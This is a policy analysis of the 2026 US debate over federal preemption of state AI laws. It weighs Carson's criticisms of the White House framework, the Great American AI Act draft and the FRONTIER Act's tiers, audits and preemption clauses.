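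Carson compares the framework to a law that lets families sue an airline after a crash but prohibits anyone from testing planes before takeoff. Under the framework, developers could still test their models, but states could not require them to. The federal government certifies aircraft, and few people would want fifty states to do it separately. When Congress barred states in 1978 from regulating airline fares and routes, federal safety regulation continued. The White House would remove states' power over AI development without creating a federal test for models before release. This difference supports Carson's argument about missing federal rules, but it gives little reason to have states do the testing.

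### Artists and electricity bills

Carson argues that leaving the copyright question to the courts only looks neutral, because poorly paid artists would have to fight very rich companies there. His worry about litigation is reasonable but has little to do with preemption, since copyright is already mainly federal law and artists would lose little copyright protection if Congress overrode state AI laws.

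He again leaves out the White House's suggestions that Congress consider letting creators negotiate payment from AI companies as a group without breaking antitrust law, and creating a federal right against unauthorized AI copies of a person's voice or likeness. The White House says the law on group negotiation should not address when AI companies need a license, so a company that expects to win in court would have little reason to pay. Even so, Kraus thinks the administration's refusal to ask Congress to declare AI training on copyrighted work legal may be the framework's biggest threat to the industry.

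In the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, seven technology companies voluntarily committed to the White House to keep data centers from raising household electricity bills. Carson accepts that the framework would turn this pledge into law but doubts that the law would work. He argues that even a data center with its own power plant adds to demand for transmission lines, fuel and land, and that other customers end up paying. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) replies that on-site generation eases the strain on the grid, and that some flexible data centers could lower local bills.

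The White House's stated goal is broader than the measure Carson attacks. It asks Congress to ensure that new AI data centers do not raise residential customers' electricity costs, whatever the cause. It does not explain how Congress could separate those costs from other factors that affect electricity prices, so his doubts are fair. But he does not mention that the framework exempts zoning laws that determine where AI infrastructure goes, which would preserve an important state power for residents who oppose a data center.

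### Would it tie lawmakers' hands "for decades"?

Carson concludes that the framework would constrain lawmakers "for decades" and entrench a system that "prevents federal oversight". Neither claim comes from the framework's text. The framework is not binding and sets no period for preemption. If Congress enacted it, a later Congress could repeal it with an ordinary law.

"For decades" is easier to defend as a prediction about politics. Repeal normally needs both chambers and the president's signature, and companies that benefit from a preemption law will lobby to keep it. The 1978 airline preemption provision is still in force. State legislators could not lift the restriction themselves, and the framework doesn't recommend an expiry date. Carson could have said that preemption might last for decades if Congress passed it without an expiry date.

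The claim about federal oversight is harder to defend. The White House opposes a new AI regulator, but it would leave existing agencies in charge of AI in their own sectors, and it asks Congress to give national security agencies the expertise to understand frontier models.

### Does existing law fill the gap?

Supporters of preemption say Carson ignores existing law when he describes the public as unprotected. Fraud and hiring discrimination are illegal whether or not AI is involved, and negligence and product liability law can apply to a harmful chatbot. Congress also passed the Take It Down Act, which requires most online platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including AI fakes. The threat of a lawsuit can make a company careful before anyone gets hurt, which weakens Carson's claim that harm must come first.

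How well that works depends on whether injured people can win. Just Security reports that chatbot developers, in cases over suicides and violence, argue that their products are services and so fall outside product liability law. They also deny owing a duty of care to users who turn to a chatbot for therapy. If the courts agree, existing law covers much less than supporters of preemption suggest, and the White House framework would limit states' power to close the gap with new laws. The cases are still undecided, so it is too early to say that existing law is enough.

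The Foundation for American Innovation defends the framework differently. It says that after the moratorium fight, people broadly agreed that Congress should not preempt state laws without a national framework, and that the White House has now begun to supply one. It makes a good case on age checks, which are hard to run state by state. Castro (2025), in *The White House AI Order Sends the Right Message*, had already argued that Congress's failure to act justified the administration's intervention against the state patchwork. Carson concludes from the same inaction that the state laws should stay.

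Yet the foundation concedes much of Carson's central point. It notes that the framework has no transparency or safety testing requirements for frontier developers and no whistleblower protections, although California and New York already have such laws, and it urges Congress to add national disclosure rules. Opponents of the framework list the same missing protections, but their criticism is hard to dismiss as campaign rhetoric because the foundation supports the framework.

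Carson does not discuss catastrophic risk in his article, such as an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon. Frontier safety would have been a clearer example than copyright or electricity. Kraus thinks California's SB 53 could lose its requirement that developers publish and follow safety frameworks, and the White House proposed no federal version. Carson probably chose his subjects because he was testing the promise in Trump's order, and children and electricity bills also matter to far more voters. His argument for testing models before release applies equally to catastrophic risks, but in the article he makes it only for children.

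## House bills that add federal rules: floor, ceiling and state authority

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill containing the federal rules for frontier developers that the White House had left out. The draft would regulate the largest AI companies and, in exchange, stop states from regulating model development for three years. Carson could no longer say that Congress was offering nothing in return for overriding state laws. He still opposed the draft, but he was milder about the bill that replaced it in July.

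### The Great American AI Act draft

The Great American AI Act draft, released on June 4, is 269 pages long, and many of those pages are about workers, schools and research. Its safety rules are based heavily on California's SB 53. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. They would have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger was imminent. A federally licensed auditor would check their precautions twice a year. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could help enforce the rules.

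In return, states could not pass, keep or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including training and fine-tuning a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States would keep generally applicable laws, common-law claims such as product liability, and rules on how companies offer or use AI after deployment. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the federal transparency and audit rules would also expire after three years, so they and the limits on states would end together unless Congress renewed them.

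Carson said the draft turned "the current floor on state AI legislation" into "a federal ceiling" (MacKenzie, *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*). He called tying state lawmakers' hands "a generational mistake".

"Ceiling" is accurate for frontier safety, where the draft would apply rules much like California's nationwide and stop states from going further. Trahan's office preferred to say that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws, but Roll Call points out that the text doesn't distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The draft is closer to a moratorium on some other subjects. For example, it would override California's requirement that developers summarize their training data, and would not require the same of small developers. The draft does not limit how strictly states may regulate the use of a model once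 a company has deployed it.

Three years is a long time in AI, so "generational" may be a fair word for a three-year bar. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, pointed out in *AI Federalism* (2025) that ChatGPT had not yet been released three years before he wrote. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he worries less about the laws the draft would suspend than about those it would stop states from passing in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks may be greater.

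That week ARI launched advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation". It had also spent a month collecting thousands of petitions against preemption from voters there, working with Public Citizen, Demand Progress, Encode and other groups. The petition drive began before the draft came out, so it measured opposition to preemption in general. The advertisement's wording suggests a much broader ban than the one Trahan proposed.

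Other critics objected after reading the text. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. NetChoice generally supported the effort but thought its auditing rules were too aggressive.

### Which state laws would the draft override?

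ARI's press release said that state laws protecting artists, civil rights enforcement and children online were "at stake". The claim is partly right about each subject. It appears in ARI's own text, not in Carson's quoted statement.

For artists, the clearest example is AB 2013, the California training-data law that xAI failed to block in March. An artist might use the data summaries it requires to find out whether a company had trained a model on her work. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, confirms that the draft would override this law and part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated content. The draft would leave copyright law in place.

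Ordinary civil rights laws would also remain. But Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt Colorado's rewritten AI law and a Texas law that prohibits developing AI systems with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material.

It is harder to predict whether chatbot laws would survive. DLA Piper expects laws on companion chatbots to survive because they apply after deployment. Bullock is less sure, because courts often look at a law's effects as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, California had banned the sale of certain pork, and a federal statute barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. The Supreme Court held that the statute preempted the ban because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses".

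Suppose a state bans companies from offering minors a chatbot that encourages self-harm. If a company can comply by adding an age check or a filter, the law looks like a rule about deployment. If it can comply only by retraining the model, a court might call the law a rule about development. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds the same difficulty in classifying laws that would change how companies train or test a model before release.

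ARI therefore had reason to name all three subjects, though its readers could easily have concluded that states would lose their civil rights and child protection laws altogether. Bullock suggested that if the sponsors meant to override only state laws on catastrophic risk, they should say so. He expected that many of the draft's opponents would then support it or stay neutral.

### The FRONTIER Act

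Obernolte and Trahan largely took that advice. On July 23 they introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which keeps the frontier safety part of the June draft and narrows the draft's preemption. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would sort developers into tiers by size, and each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below it.

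| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register with the Commerce Department; undergo a yearly independent audit |
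| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed independent verification organization to assess its precautions continuously |

The Secretary of Commerce could also order a company to stop developing, deploying or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day.

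States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. They would keep generally applicable laws, rules for people and businesses that deploy or use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules for their own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions would probably preserve the Texas and Idaho child safety laws that Bullock worried about in June. California's training-data law also looks safer, since it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

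Bullock had called the June draft "net-negative as written". He still saw flaws in the new bill but called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". His comment appears in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, a press release that collects praise for the bill. Encode, ARI's partner in the Massachusetts petition drive, also told Trahan's office that the bill was "meaningfully better" than the draft. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the bill as a way to protect the public while giving developers "clear rules of the road".

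### What Carson still objected to

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson said he was "pleased" that the sponsors had addressed "some of the critical concerns" about the draft, but did not say which ones. He then made three objections to the preemption clause.

Carson first objected to the bill's timing. It relies on a market of private organizations to check companies' safety work, which he said would "take years to set up", while preemption would be "effective immediately". The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and the organizations would then have to get licenses and hire people who understand frontier models. Carson's estimate of years is a guess, but a plausible one. The gap would be smaller for transparency and incident reports, which don't need an outside verifier. It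 could be serious for audits, because Illinois might lose its own requirement before anyone was ready to carry out the federal one.

Carson is probably right that the California, New York and Illinois laws are at risk, because Trahan's office says the ban on "new" obligations is aimed at them. A court might still read "new" as exempting laws that states have already passed. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which praised the bill, also asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements are ready.

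Carson was also concerned that "drafting issues" might extend the clause from catastrophic risk to ordinary safety problems affecting patients and consumers. He did not say which wording he meant. One possibility is that "catastrophic-risk" limits only the first of the three areas, transparency, and not auditing or incident reporting. On that reading, the bill could block a state from requiring the developer of a diagnostic tool to have an outsider check it for errors. The exemption for deployers would protect a state rule for the hospital that uses the tool, but perhaps not one for the company that built it. Congress could fix this by repeating the words "catastrophic risk" in each of the three areas.

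He also complained that the July bill's preemption clause had no expiry date, "permanently tying the hands of states on AI laws". The clause would restrict states only in the areas it covers, and a later Congress could repeal it. But the sponsors had moved away from what Carson wanted on this point, since the June draft would have restored states' powers after three years.

Besides preemption, Carson objected to letting companies decide for themselves whether a dangerous model's benefits justified releasing it. He credited the bill with letting the government halt deployment later, but thought the initial decision deserved "serious debate". The largest developers' outside verifiers would also assess whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk. The verifiers would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but the bill does not require their approval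 before release. ARI separately criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations, a complaint absent from Carson's own statement.

### Terms Carson might accept

Carson has not promised to support the FRONTIER Act if Congress fixes these problems. But the sponsors could make the changes he requests in his statement without giving up preemption. They could keep state laws in force until the federal system works, confine the clause to catastrophic risk, and set an end date. This position is much milder than his phrase "generational mistake", and it fits Public First Action's opposition to preemption without a strong federal standard. Anthropic, one of the group's funders, took a similar position in June when it urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state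 AI laws*.

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act that offered more than Carson had asked for, and said the full text would follow. Broadband Breakfast describes the update as calling for "floor preemption", under which the federal rules would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. Democrats will control the House from January, which should improve such a bill's chances there.

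A floor would answer most of Carson's complaints about preemption. States could respond to new dangers with stricter rules, so the missing expiry date would matter much less. A floor would not necessarily close the timing gap, because a court might compare a working state law with a stronger federal requirement that nobody could yet carry out. Someone would also have to decide what counts as "more protective", since a state law might require faster incident reports than the federal one but impose smaller fines.

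Supporters of a single national rule would gain much less from a floor than from a ceiling, and it isn't obvious why they would accept federal audits in return for so little preemption.

A brief search in early December 2026 found no public response from Carson to Trahan's revision or to the preemption wording in an Anthropic draft bill that leaked in October. His view of the Anthropic bill would show how he applies his terms to a proposal from a company that funds his political work.

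### Should states be the backstop?

Carson objects to a ceiling because, he argues, states act in time and Congress doesn't. In June he said that state lawmakers had been "a backstop for tech accountability" for two decades while Congress "stalled on creating guardrails". AI changes quickly, so he wants states to be free to deal with harms that Congress did not foresee when it wrote a federal law. His case for state power is practical, and he doesn't argue that the Constitution forbids Congress to preempt state AI laws.

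The record supports Carson on speed. Three states have passed frontier safety laws, while LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the July bill still in committee. Bullock adds that because state laws are much easier to pass than federal ones, a federal law barring new state laws could lock in 2026 rules long after they become inadequate.

States have been less able to make companies do much. Bullock notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones safety framework in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. Illinois requires outside audits, but the companies choose and pay their auditors, and Bullock fears that auditors will compete to be the least demanding. The Commerce Department, which has far more staff and expertise than a state agency, could license auditors and set minimum standards. This is a good reason for a federal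 law, and Carson doesn't mention it when he praises the states. But the law wouldn't need a ceiling, because Commerce could do the same work under a federal floor.

Carson does not dispute that Congress may override state AI laws, so the R Street Institute's objection that federalism is not another name for "states' rights" does not counter his position. The institute's more useful argument is that Congress overrode conflicting state laws, to varying degrees, as railroads, aviation and the internet developed, and should now do so for AI.

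Bullock finds a slower process in much the same history. Cities regulated electricity first, and states began to take over in 1907. In 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress put interstate transmission and wholesale sales under federal regulation and left retail sales to the states. He argues that nobody could have worked out that division in the 1880s, when electricity first reached homes. His account supports both R Street's view that some federal control is likely to be necessary and Carson's worry about fixing the boundary between federal and state authority too early.

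The hardest objection for Carson is that a large state can in effect set AI rules for the whole country. Longe and Barkley (2025) argue in *AI Regulation's State-by-State Chaos Shows the Need for Federal Leadership* that SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed, would have meant "one state dictating terms to 49 others", because most major AI companies are based in California. Carson describes state lawmakers as "fighting for families and communities", but California's lawmakers would also be deciding for families in other states if they regulated model training. Trahan's floor would leave this problem in place.

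Longe and Barkley also ask why states that can organize against preemption can't agree on rules. The three state laws on frontier safety have since come close to matching, but that doesn't help voters in the other 47 states.

Bullock would divide authority by subject. He thinks states have the best claim to regulate local matters of health, safety and welfare, and Congress to regulate interstate commerce and national security. He puts most frontier AI development under federal authority. He would also limit preemption to what Congress actually regulates, so a federal transparency law for frontier models could replace state transparency laws but should not affect state rules on self-driving cars.

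By that standard, Carson had a strong case against the June draft, which regulated catastrophic risk but overrode development laws on many other subjects. His case against the July bill is weaker because its preemption covers roughly what its federal rules cover. But Bullock also wants preemption to be temporary, preferably two years, so that Congress can keep learning from what states try. The July bill has no time limit, so Carson's objection to permanent preemption is sound even by the standard of Bullock, one of the bill's warmest supporters.
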